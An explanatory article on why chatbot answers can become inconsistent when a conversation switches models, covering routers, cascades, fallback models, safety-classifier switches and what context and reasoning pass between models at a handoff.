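# Model switching within a chat: routers, fallback models and version changes as causes of inconsistent answers

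## How a chatbot produces each reply, and what can change between replies

Model switching within a chat is the use of more than one language model to answer messages in a single conversation. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude is a product, and the model is the part of it that writes the text. Each model is a trained set of numerical weights that generates a continuation of the input. A product may use several models, and its operator may replace any of them without changing the name on the screen. The replies can then seem to the user to come from a single author even though two or more models wrote them.

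Chat services commonly switch models partway through a conversation. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) lists upgrades, routing between providers and fallbacks as reasons for the switch. The point where one model takes over from another is called a handoff. The model before it is the predecessor, and the model after it is the successor, which has to continue a conversation it did not write. How much the answers suffer depends partly on what the successor receives.

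### One reply, step by step

In an invented chat of six turns, each consisting of a user message and its reply, a tenant explains at turn 1 that she has moved out of a flat after three years and her landlord wants to keep part of the deposit to pay for repainting. At turn 2 she asks whether the landlord may do this. The chatbot answers firmly that the landlord may not, because repainting after ordinary wear is the landlord's expense, and that she should ask for the whole deposit back. She pastes in a clause from her lease at turn 3 and asks for a draft letter at turn 4. A friend then disagrees with the advice, and at turn 5 she writes, "Why did you tell me that?" At turn 6 she asks whether to send the letter. Deposit law differs between countries, but the example depends only on the firm answer at turn 2 and the later question about where it came from.

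When she sends her six-word message at turn 5, the app puts other text in front of it. It starts with the system prompt, a set of instructions from the provider that the user usually never sees. It then adds whatever the product has saved about her, such as notes from earlier chats and her preferences on tone, followed by the transcript of everything she and the chatbot wrote in turns 1 to 4. Software joins these pieces and the new message into one long sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), with markers to show where each part begins and a final marker that opens the chatbot's turn.

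The model takes this sequence and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again, repeating these steps until it draws a token that means "stop". Because the draw is random, the same model can give different answers to the same input. At turn 6 the procedure starts again, with the turn 5 exchange now part of the transcript.

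The model keeps no memory of its own between these runs, and its weights do not change during the chat. In October 2026 OpenAI described each request to its models as "independent and stateless". The December 2026 version of Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* states that a developer by default sends the full conversation history with every request. (An API is the interface through which other companies' software uses a model.) Both providers can also store the conversation on their own servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it. The model still has to read it again, and OpenAI bills all the earlier input in a stored chain as fresh input each time.

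### Who wrote the earlier turns

The transcript identifies who wrote each entry only by role, usually "system" for the operator's instructions, "user" for the person and "assistant" for the chatbot. In Anthropic's format, the reply a developer receives includes a field naming the model, but the entry the developer then adds to the history has only a role and the content. Earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude, and in Anthropic's example the developer has typed one by hand.

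So at turn 5, the input includes the firm "no" from turn 2, labelled "assistant", the same label the new reply will have. The label doesn't change if a different model has taken over since turn 2. The style of the earlier replies may hint that another model wrote them, but the format doesn't indicate it.

An operator could fix this easily. On its newer models, Anthropic lets developers insert a system message partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the original system prompt. That message could state that another model wrote the earlier turns. Khraishi and colleagues suggest such a short handoff instruction and advise operators to log which model wrote each turn. The log alone helps only the operator, because a model can't use the information unless someone puts it into the text.

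### What a different model does not receive

When a chat switches models, the new model receives as much of the transcript as fits in its context window, but it may not receive the earlier model's internal computations or hidden reasoning. Losing the computations mostly adds time and expense, but losing the reasoning can remove the grounds for an earlier answer.

Nearly all current chatbots run on transformers, a type of neural network that works in layers. In each layer the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To process token *i*, it forms a third list, the query, compares this with the keys of all the tokens up to that point, and takes a weighted average of their values:

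$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here *q*, *k* and *v* are the query, key and value, and *d* is the length of a key. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the server stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. Providers often keep this cache from one turn to the next, and the saving is large. In December 2026, Anthropic charged $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, but $0.20 per million for tokens read from a cache, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

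When a chat switches models, the new model cannot use the previous model's cache. The cached keys and values are computed with the previous model's weights, and the new model has different weights and often a different number of layers. Bala (2026), in *Claude Code Costs Act II*, reports the same result from measured traffic between a coding tool and two Claude models. The source is a set of personal slides, not provider documentation, but the result is consistent with how keys and values are computed.

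The user may lose some time while the successor model reads the transcript from the beginning, but she loses no text, because the cache contains only what can be recomputed from the text and the weights. If the cache expires and the same model rereads the transcript, it reaches the same internal state, apart from small rounding differences, whereas a successor reaches a different state from the same words. If the lease clause at turn 3 was ambiguous, the two models may interpret it differently, and the transcript may not show that anything has changed.

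A reasoning model writes intermediate text before it answers, and nobody can rebuild this hidden reasoning from the visible transcript. At turn 2, the model may have written several hundred tokens on the difference between wear and damage, but the tenant saw only the conclusion. If that text is missing at turn 5, the model that has to explain the earlier answer doesn't have the reasoning behind it.

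Older models lose their reasoning from earlier turns even without a switch. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, in a copy from August 2025, describes an API that automatically strips this reasoning. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the rule depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 and its successors keep the reasoning from all turns, as do the newer models in Anthropic's other lines, while older models keep only the reasoning from the current turn. OpenAI made a similar change with GPT-5.6. Its earlier models leave out reasoning from previous turns by default, while the GPT-5.6 models include it where it is available. For an older model, a switch between turn 2 and turn 5 therefore causes no additional loss of reasoning.

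When a chat switches between newer models, the new model may not receive the earlier reasoning. OpenAI lets models share reasoning only within a family, and its API omits the incompatible part when a conversation moves to another family, even if the developer has requested the reasoning from all turns. Anthropic returns reasoning to developers as encrypted "thinking blocks", which only the model that produced them and certain other models can read. Whether the new model can read them depends partly on whether the switch is up or down Anthropic's range, which runs from Haiku through Sonnet and Opus to Fable. The table gives some cases from the two providers' developer pages of November 2026; the Claude rows apply to Anthropic's own API.

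| The conversation moves from | to | Does the earlier reasoning pass over? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | No |

The asymmetry is a deliberate defence against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. Anthropic prohibits distillation when the purpose is to copy Claude without permission. *Preserved thinking*, an Anthropic help article (December 2026 version), lists among the company's defences a restriction on moving reasoning from more advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards. As a side effect, reasoning tends to disappear when a chat switches to a less capable model. For instance, when Fable 5.2 declines a request on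 safety grounds, a developer can have Anthropic's server retry it on Claude Opus 5 or Opus 4.8, but according to Anthropic the fallback model does not receive Fable's thinking blocks.

Little of this is visible from outside. The text of the conversation remains, the request succeeds, and Anthropic warns developers only about higher cost and a slower first turn after the switch. Anthropic's developer page *Preserved thinking* (September 2026) adds that the API always drops blocks the current model cannot read, but reports this only to developers who have turned on a particular option.

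Google's *Thought signatures* describes a comparable feature of its Gemini models. The signatures are encrypted representations of the model's reasoning, which developers should pass back unchanged with the history. A history from another model may lack these signatures. If the history includes calls to outside tools, Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* offers a way to skip the signature check, but only as a last resort, because skipping it lowers the model's performance.

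These rules apply to developer interfaces, and a consumer app may add its own. Anthropic states that the Claude.ai app handles thinking blocks for the user, so the app probably follows the same rules, though the statement does not prove it.

### What can change under the same name

A change of weights is the most complete kind of change, since it replaces the model itself, and it can affect a conversation that is months old. OpenAI retired ChatGPT's GPT-5 models on February 13, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* (June 2026 copy) says that older chats now run on GPT-5.5 equivalents, so the output may differ when a user continues them.

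The system prompt can change while the weights stay fixed. Some applications rebuild it for every request, and Anthropic lists the current time, the remaining token budget and newly discovered project details as typical contents. The user's settings can have a similar effect. OpenAI says that changes to ChatGPT's personalization options, which govern tone and length, apply immediately to every chat, including those in progress. If the tenant chose a more concise style after turn 4, the explanation at turn 5 could read as if someone else had written it.

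The reasoning effort setting controls how much intermediate work a model does before it answers. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them. Anthropic includes the effort level in the prompt, so changing the level alters the text that the model reads. Switching models can also change the effort level without anyone choosing it. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Fable 5.2 to high, so Anthropic points out that a request that doesn't specify a level runs one level higher after a switch from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2. ChatGPT users on paid plans can set the thinking time themselves. But OpenAI notes that when the fast "Instant" model hands a message to the slower "Thinking" model, the app may not show the switch if the reasoning is brief.

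The context window is the largest amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can consider at once. OpenAI counts input, output and reasoning toward this limit. According to OpenAI, in June 2026 ChatGPT Plus subscribers had a window of 32,000 tokens with GPT-5.5 Instant and 256,000, half of it for input, if they manually selected Thinking. On the free plan, Instant had a window of 16,000. A long lease pasted in at turn 3 might fit easily into one of these windows but push the early turns out of another.

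The rest is server configuration, which includes the numerical precision of the calculations, the rules for choosing the next token, and the software that assembles the prompt. Users can see almost none of this, and even developers can miss a change. For example, if a developer turns reasoning on or off mid-turn, such as after the model calls a web search but before it receives the result, Anthropic's API disables reasoning for that request without returning an error.

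Four routes lead to such changes in an ordinary chat:

- A router, which is software that chooses a model for each message, may send an easy question to a fast model and a harder one to a reasoning model.
- A safety switch moves a message to another model after an automated check on its content; in Claude, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes, a less capable model then answers the blocked request in the same conversation, with a notice to the user.
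- A downgrade puts a smaller model in place when the user has reached a usage limit or the provider is short of capacity.
- An update replaces the model, its instructions or its settings while the conversation is still open.

Any of the four could happen between turn 2 and turn 5 of the tenant's chat. Her question would then go to a model that has the firm "no" in its input, labelled "assistant", but quite possibly none of the reasoning that led to it. The "you" in her question refers to a model that is no longer answering. The new model may accept the earlier advice as its own, reject it or make up a reason for it, depending on how models treat text that another model wrote.

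## Automatic routers that choose a model for each message

A router picks a model before any model has started to answer, so it can use only the new message and perhaps the conversation so far. It has to decide quickly because the user is waiting. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), ChatGPT's router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and any explicit wish of the user, such as "think hard about this". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a September 2025 statement about sensitive conversations that routing happens "on a per-message basis" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The model can therefore change at any turn in a routed chat.

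### How a router decides

A typical router predicts two things for every model it can use: how likely the model is to answer this message well, and what the answer will cost. It then picks the model with the best balance of the two. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, give the usual rule as predicted accuracy minus λ times predicted cost, where λ is a penalty that the operator sets. With only a fast model *F* and a reasoning model *R* to choose from, the router uses the reasoning model when

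$$\hat q_R-\hat q_F>\lambda\,(\hat c_R-\hat c_F)$$

Here *q̂* is the predicted chance of a good answer and *ĉ* is the predicted cost. The router uses the stronger model if that model's predicted advantage exceeds its extra cost multiplied by λ. Raising λ sends fewer messages to the stronger model.

Suppose the tenant asks at turn 2 whether the landlord may charge her for repainting, and a router predicts a 70% chance of a good answer from the fast model and 85% from the reasoning model. If the router needs a 10-point gap to choose the reasoning model, that model gets the question and writes the firm "no". At turn 5 she types "Why did you tell me that?" This looks easy, so the router predicts 90% and 94%, and the fast model replies. The numbers are invented, but a router can easily behave like this, because a short follow-up may look simple even when a good reply depends on reasoning that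 another model did three turns earlier.

According to Wang and colleagues, many routers are trained on records of which models answered which questions correctly. RouteLLM, which Isaac Ong and colleagues presented in 2025, learns instead from people's preferences between pairs of answers. "Semantic" routers sort messages into clusters by meaning and assign one model to each cluster.

The rule has a consequence that users may not expect: the hardest questions often stay with the weaker model. Wang and colleagues show why with the Rasch model, a standard formula from educational testing. It gives a model of ability θ the chance σ(θ − *d*) of answering a question of difficulty *d*, where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). The gain from using a model of ability θ₁ instead of a weaker one of ability θ₂ is then

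$$\sigma(\theta_1-d)-\sigma(\theta_2-d)$$

The stronger model's advantage is largest when a question's difficulty lies halfway between the two models' abilities. If those abilities are 2 and 0, the models answer a question of difficulty 1 correctly 73% and 27% of the time, so the stronger one adds 46 percentage points. On a question of difficulty 5, they succeed about 5% and 1% of the time, and the stronger one adds only 4 points. A router that follows the rule would pay for the stronger model on the first question and probably not on the second. Benchmark data from Wang and colleagues are consistent with this. Sending the stronger model the questions between the 60th and 80th percentiles of difficulty gave an accuracy 6.3 points higher than sending it the hardest fifth.

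### Cascades

A cascade tries a cheap model first, then decides whether to use a more expensive one. The best-known early example is FrugalGPT, which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou described in 2023. It sends a question to a cheap model and uses a small scoring model to estimate whether the answer is reliable. If the score passes a threshold, it returns the answer. Otherwise it sends the question to a more expensive model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents, programs in which a model chooses and uses tools. A small model picks a tool in about 30 milliseconds, and a large language model takes over if the small model's confidence is below a threshold, set at 0.65 in the sample code.

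A cascade can judge an actual answer, whereas a router has to predict how good the answer will be. However, a cascade uses two models for some messages. If the cheap model costs 1 unit per reply, the expensive one costs 10, and one message in ten is sent to the expensive model, a router spends 1.9 units per message on average and a cascade 2.0, excluding the cost of routing or scoring. Both are far cheaper than using the expensive model every time. In a chat, the added delay matters more than the small difference in cost, since the app can't safely show the cheap model's answer until it has passed the check, and a user whose message is sent to the expensive model has to wait for both.

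Cascades and routers affect the consistency of a conversation in much the same way. The transcript contains only the answers the user received, so a cascade that escalates at turn 2 but not at turn 5 leaves the same mix of models in the transcript as a router that made those choices in advance.

### How well routers choose

The most direct recent evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested six commercial routers in 14 settings. They gave each router 800 questions from 17 benchmarks, on tasks such as coding, mathematics and office work, and recorded which model it picked. They then generated and graded the answers themselves, so that prices and grading were the same for every router. For comparison, they used a router that ignores the question and chooses at random between two good models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, in whatever proportion gives the same average cost as the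 router being tested.

None of the commercial routers beat the random one. Their accuracy was 1.0 to 10.5 percentage points lower, and the difference was within the margin of error only for vLLM Semantic Router, which the researchers had fitted on their own training data. Limiting the random router to models that each commercial router could also use didn't change the conclusion.

Two of the tested products let developers have a model chosen automatically. Microsoft Azure's router scored 8.4 points below the random choice in its "balanced" setting and 2.2 points below in its "quality" setting. The standard automatic router from OpenRouter, which offers models from many companies, scored 3.3 to 5.5 points below the random choice. A person using an app built on either service could get replies from several models, perhaps from different companies, in one chat.

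The choices also had little to do with difficulty. Wang and colleagues measured this with a statistic that is +1 when harder questions always go to more capable models and 0 when there is no such tendency. No commercial router scored above +0.20. Most of them responded more to the benchmark a question came from than to its difficulty, which suggests they react to subject matter and style of wording. Five of the settings also tended to send questions with long answers to cheaper models, although harder questions usually have longer answers. The cost rule encourages this because an expensive model costs least to use when its answer is short.

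If chat routers behave similarly, a change of topic or phrasing could make them switch models even when the new question is no harder than the last. The tenant might get one model while she discusses the law and another when she asks for a draft letter. The study can't establish this because it used single questions rather than conversations, measured accuracy rather than consistency, and didn't include ChatGPT's router. It is also a preprint by employees of a company, Fastino Labs, who included a router they designed. The results do little to promote that router, which followed difficulty more closely but was no more accurate than random choice at the same cost.

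### How often a chat mixes models

A simple calculation shows how quickly occasional routing produces mixed conversations. Suppose each message goes to the reasoning model with probability *p*, independently of the others, and otherwise to the fast model. In a chat of *n* turns, the chance that the reasoning model writes every reply is *p*ⁿ, and the chance that the fast model does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Everything else is a mixture:

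$$P(\text{both models})=1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

A handoff occurs when two neighbouring turns go to different models, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). A chat of *n* turns has *n* − 1 neighbouring pairs, so the expected number of handoffs is 2(*n* − 1)*p*(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 10, the chance of a mixed chat is about 65%, and the expected number of handoffs is 1.6. The table gives other cases, including a six-turn chat like the tenant's.

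| Share of messages sent to the reasoning model | 6 turns | 10 turns | 30 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% mixed, 0.2 handoffs | 18% mixed, 0.4 handoffs | 45% mixed, 1.1 handoffs |
| 10% | 47% mixed, 0.9 handoffs | 65% mixed, 1.6 handoffs | 96% mixed, 5.2 handoffs |
| 30% | 88% mixed, 2.1 handoffs | 97% mixed, 3.8 handoffs | over 99% mixed, 12.2 handoffs |

These values of *p* are illustrations and don't describe any product. The random router in the study by Wang and colleagues would produce exactly this pattern if someone used it in a chat. Real routing isn't independent from one message to the next, because a conversation that is difficult or casual tends to stay that way.

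This clustering makes mixed chats less common. Suppose the router keeps the model it used last with probability 0.8, and otherwise makes a fresh choice, picking the reasoning model with probability *p* = 0.1. The reasoning model still answers one message in ten overall, but the chance that a ten-turn chat contains both models falls from 65% to about 23%, and the expected number of handoffs falls from 1.6 to 0.3. The overall share of messages that go to each model is therefore a poor guide to how often an individual user meets a handoff. Measuring that would require the provider's records of whole conversations.

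### ChatGPT's router from 2025 to 2026

Before August 2025, ChatGPT users chose from a list of models with names such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the menu a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, replaced the menu with a single name. That name covered a fast model (gpt-5-main), a reasoning model (gpt-5-thinking) and a router that chose between them. Smaller versions of both models took over when users reached their usage limits.

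OpenAI said it continuously trained the router on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct. If a user received a quick answer and then manually selected the reasoning model, that switch could indicate that the router had chosen badly. Because training was continuous, the same message might also go to different models in different weeks. OpenAI didn't disclose how the router was built, as *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* noted, so outsiders can't determine its threshold or which messages it would have escalated. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that presenting such a system under one name makes it unclear what "the model" is.

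Many users had assumed that GPT-5 was one model, and after the launch they complained about weaker answers and about losing the older models they liked. Goldman reports that OpenAI said within days that it had fixed faulty routing, but she doesn't describe the fault. One founder she quoted said that it "feels like magic" when routing works and "feels broken" when it doesn't.

Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who had studied routing, told Goldman he believed the contradictions arose because the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models and joined the results. He said he couldn't confirm this, and OpenAI's description doesn't support it, since the system card describes choosing a model but doesn't mention dividing a message. Contradictions between turns can occur without any such division, because the fast model may contradict what the reasoning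 model wrote earlier.

OpenAI soon gave users back some control. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* described three settings. Auto kept the router, while Fast and Thinking let the user choose. Altman expected most users to want Auto. OpenAI also restored GPT-4o for paying customers and added a label that showed which model had written a reply when the user moved the pointer over the Regenerate button. Users could then check for a handoff, but only after the answer had arrived.

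In November 2025, OpenAI kept its router but also released GPT-5.1 Instant, a fast model that determines when to use more reasoning. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 to all ChatGPT users* (2025) reported this feature, which meant a hard question could get more reasoning without a change of model.

A month later, OpenAI removed the router from its free plan and from Go, its cheapest subscription. A release note of December 11, 2025, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, announced the removal of "automatic model switching for reasoning" on these plans. Their users now got GPT-5.2 Instant by default. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* criticised the decision, arguing that people are used to treating a fast answer as a good one and that OpenAI should teach them otherwise.

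Paying users kept automatic switching, but in March 2026 OpenAI moved it from the model menu to a settings screen. The menu was reduced to Instant, Thinking and Pro, and Auto became an option called "Auto-switch to Thinking", according to a copy of the announcement in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). The option was already on for anyone whose last chat had used Auto.

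In June 2026, a user who selected Instant could still get an answer from the Thinking model, though OpenAI let users turn this switching off. Automatic switches didn't count toward the limit on manually chosen Thinking messages, so users couldn't notice them by tracking that limit. OpenAI was by then describing GPT-5.5 Instant as an "auto-switching system" and as the default for all logged-in users, so it is unclear whether the December exclusion of free users was still fully in force.

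The larger change came on August 6, 2026, when OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that on Plus and Pro, two of the paid plans, the same model would now write both the quick replies and the more carefully reasoned ones. Users got a slider to set how much thought went into an answer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* also described one model replacing the switch between two. The change reached Plus and Pro users a year after OpenAI promised in the GPT-5 system card to combine the models "in the near future".

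OpenAI gave consistency as a reason for the change. It wanted a move to higher effort to feel like the same model taking more time, not like a switch to another model with its own tone or style. OpenAI thus implicitly admitted that the earlier arrangement could feel like a switch. The announcement reports fewer factual errors than with GPT-5.5 Instant but includes no measurement of consistency between effort levels, so it is unclear whether the change made answers more consistent.

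Automatic switching from Instant to Thinking lasted a few weeks longer than the separate models. OpenAI retired it for Plus and Pro users worldwide on September 14, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The October 2026 copy of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that even asking the model to "think harder" would no longer change the thinking level, although a phrase like this had been one of the router's inputs fourteen months earlier.

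### The rules in November 2026

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6.2 in ordinary chats on November 23, 2026, for the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026). In accounts that have it, the "Latest" option uses GPT-6.2 at every level from Instant to the highest thinking level the plan allows, except Pro. In accounts still waiting for it, "Latest" uses GPT-6 at the same levels. The table is based on the November 27 copy of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* and the September release note, and leaves out safety switches and usage limits.

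| Plan | Model for an ordinary chat | Extra reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | GPT-5.6 Luna | The user selects Think, which uses the same model |
| Plus | GPT-6.2 or GPT-6 | The user chooses the level; no automatic switch |
| Pro | GPT-6.2 or GPT-6 | The same, with a separate model, GPT-6 Pro, for those who select it |
| Business | GPT-6.2 or GPT-6 | ChatGPT can add it automatically while the user has Instant selected |
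| Enterprise | GPT-6.2 or GPT-6, if the workspace allows it | Separate rules for each type of managed workspace |

OpenAI announced on October 7 that the Free and Go plans would get GPT-6 Luna, but its help page from late November still lists GPT-5.6 Luna for free users. The routing rule is the same either way, because the Think button makes Luna reason more and doesn't switch to a larger model.

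Business is the one plan that clearly still has something like the old router. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, in a copy from October 30, says that ChatGPT may add reasoning while Instant is selected, which can use up part of the user's reasoning allowance. A setting called "Higher intelligence" controls this. One model serves all the levels from Instant to Extra High, so the added reasoning should change how long the model thinks but not which model answers. Some Enterprise customers may still have an older menu.

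If a Plus subscriber notices a sudden change of tone in November 2026, the cause therefore can't be a router that classified her message as difficult, though that would have been quite plausible in the autumn of 2025 or the spring of 2026. The date and plan of a chat are worth checking before anyone blames a router.

### The case for routing and the complaints

Cost is the main argument for routing. If the more expensive model costs ten times as much, as in the earlier example, sending it only one message in ten cuts the average bill by about 80% compared with using it for every message. Most users also get faster replies because they don't wait for a reasoning model to process a greeting or a simple factual question.

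Even a mediocre router may help users who never choose a model, because it sometimes selects a stronger one than the default. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* says that people largely ignored the model switcher, and expresses doubt that five levels of reasoning will help them more. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more* reported a similar view from August 2025, that some people found AI unintelligent because they had never switched to a better model. The slider of August 2026 is more useful to people who adjust controls than to people who leave the defaults alone.

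Robert Nishihara, co-founder of the software company Anyscale, told Goldman that a system of several models also lets a company upgrade one part at a time. This is convenient for the provider but can make a chat less consistent, because some answers may come from a new model and others from an old one. Nishihara doubted that one model could be best at everything and expected routing to last. A year later, OpenAI decided to use one model for both quick and slow answers in ChatGPT, which counts against his prediction there, although it still keeps a separate model for the Pro setting.

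Users' complaints in 2025 were about both control and OpenAI's motives. The Decoder reported that some users suspected OpenAI of using the router to steer expensive requests to cheaper models. Routers are meant to save money, so this was probably true in a general sense. No public evidence establishes whether OpenAI knowingly sent messages that needed the stronger model to the fast one. A company that trains its router on user preferences has some reason not to do this too often, but it also sets the cost penalty, and users can't see how large that penalty is.

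The findings of Wang and colleagues weaken the claim that a router finds the right model for each message. The argument about cost still holds, because randomly mixing a cheap and an expensive model saves money too. But if careful selection adds so little accuracy, a provider gives up less by dropping the router, and gains a conversation written by a single model. Adjusting the effort within one model keeps part of the saving, since short reasoning costs less than long reasoning, but the provider can't use a smaller model for easy messages.

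A single model can still contradict itself when it runs at different effort levels. If the tenant had asked her question at turn 2 on Instant and then moved the slider to High at turn 5, the model would have reasoned for longer and might have found an exception in her lease that it missed the first time. The answer would change for a good reason, and the tone might stay the same, but she would still have two different answers from what she reasonably takes to be one adviser.

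## Switches triggered by safety checks

OpenAI ended automatic switching from Instant to Thinking on ChatGPT's Plus and Pro plans in September 2026, but noted in October that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety". An ordinary router estimates how hard a message is, while a safety switch depends on the subject of the conversation and can override the user's choice of model. Anthropic introduced safety switching with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and its rules differ from OpenAI's on how long a switch lasts and what the user learns about it.

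### How a check changes the model

A safety switch starts with a classifier, a separate model that sorts text into categories. In Anthropic's design, if the classifier detects signs of misuse, it prevents the main model from answering. The software then sends the same request to a less capable model to answer instead.

*Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-stage cybersecurity check on Claude Opus 5. A probe examines the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each request, and passes anything suspicious to a second check. This probably saves money, since most requests are harmless and need only the first stage.

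Claude's classifiers check everything the model reads, including saved memory, files, web search results and content from connected services. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that text the user never typed can therefore cause a switch. For example, if the tenant's landlord also blames her for mould and Claude searches the web for mould's health effects, a broad biology classifier could flag the results and move the chat to another model, even though she only asked about her deposit. The check can also stop a reply that has already begun, and Anthropic has separate billing rules for that case.

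Even if a classifier is accurate, most people who trigger it may be harmless. Suppose 1 message in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier flags 99% of the dangerous messages and 1% of the harmless ones. In a million messages, it would flag 99 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99 of every 100 switches would affect someone who sent a harmless message. These numbers are invented, but the same thing happens with any classifier that detects something rare.

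Anthropic deliberately adds to these false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company blocks to reduce the chance that a harmful one gets through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

### OpenAI's temporary switches

OpenAI began testing safety routing in ChatGPT in September 2025. Nick Turley explained it after what he called "strong reactions" from users of GPT-4o, an older model OpenAI had restored for paying customers the month before. He wrote that when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the system might switch mid-chat to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to handle them with more care (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

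Suppose the tenant has chosen GPT-4o and writes at turn 5 that the dispute has kept her awake for a week and she can't cope any more. Another model might answer that message. At turn 6 she asks whether to send the letter, and GPT-4o answers again, but its transcript now includes the other model's reply, labelled "assistant".

Within a week, OpenAI changed which model received these messages. Its *Model Release Notes* for October 3, 2025 announced an update to GPT-5 Instant, the fast model. OpenAI had trained it, with advice from mental health experts, to recognise distress, calm the conversation and point people to crisis services. OpenAI said Instant now handled such messages as well as GPT-5 Thinking and would answer them sooner. From then on, the router would send sensitive conversations to Instant if the user had selected Auto or a non-reasoning model.

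This probably made the switch harder for Auto users to notice, because Instant already wrote many of their replies. GPT-4o users still got a different model. The release note gives no test results for the claim that Instant had caught up with Thinking.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the main subject of the first complaints, from ChatGPT in February 2026, but the safety switch remains. The help page from October 2026 doesn't name the model that takes over or mention any notice to the user. OpenAI also says there that GPT-5.6 may refuse some higher-risk requests about biology and cybersecurity or subject them to additional checks, so a safety check in ChatGPT doesn't always lead to a change of model.

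Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, users learned about a switch only by asking, and someone who has noticed nothing odd has no reason to ask. The answer can also mislead, because it names the model that is active when the user asks. If the tenant becomes suspicious about the reply at turn 5 and asks at turn 6 which model she is talking to, ChatGPT could truthfully answer "GPT-4o" even though another model wrote the earlier reply. To find out which model wrote it, she would have to ask about turn 5 specifically, and ChatGPT would need a record of which model wrote that reply. She could also try to find the answer in the data that her app receives.

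### Anthropic's lasting switches

Claude's rule is easier for the user to see. When a classifier blocks a request, the app shows a notice that the model has changed and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. The model picker then stays on the less capable model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. Constellation Research quoted the same rule from Anthropic in June 2026, so these parts of the design date from the launch of Fable 5.

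The replacement model depends on the model the user chose and on the subject. The table shows the rules as of October 2026, taken from the help pages for the Fable and Opus models.

| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Higher-risk biology | Development of frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
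| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No switch | No switch |

Opus 5 can take over biology requests from Fable 5 because Anthropic considers it less capable of the long biology research tasks that could lead to serious harm. Anthropic is evidently more cautious about Opus 5's cybersecurity abilities, since cybersecurity requests go to the older Opus 4.8. A Fable chat could therefore change models twice, first to Opus 5 after a biology question and then to Opus 4.8 after a cybersecurity question.

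A fourth category is distillation, for which the classifiers look for attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning. Fable 5 and 5.1 may pass such requests to an Opus model, whereas Opus 5 and 5.5 block them. Anthropic says that ordinary questions such as "why did you do that?" are not affected, so the tenant's question at turn 5 should reach whichever model she is using.

Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a less capable model. If a user lets the switch happen and later returns to the stronger model, the conversation may fall back again, because the flagged request is still in the transcript and the classifiers check it each time.

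Software that other companies build on Claude may behave differently. When a request through the API is flagged, it stops and the API returns a reason for the refusal, unless the developer has set up a fallback. If Anthropic's server retries the request, the response records the change of model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. It is then up to the developer to show this to the user.

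### One break or several

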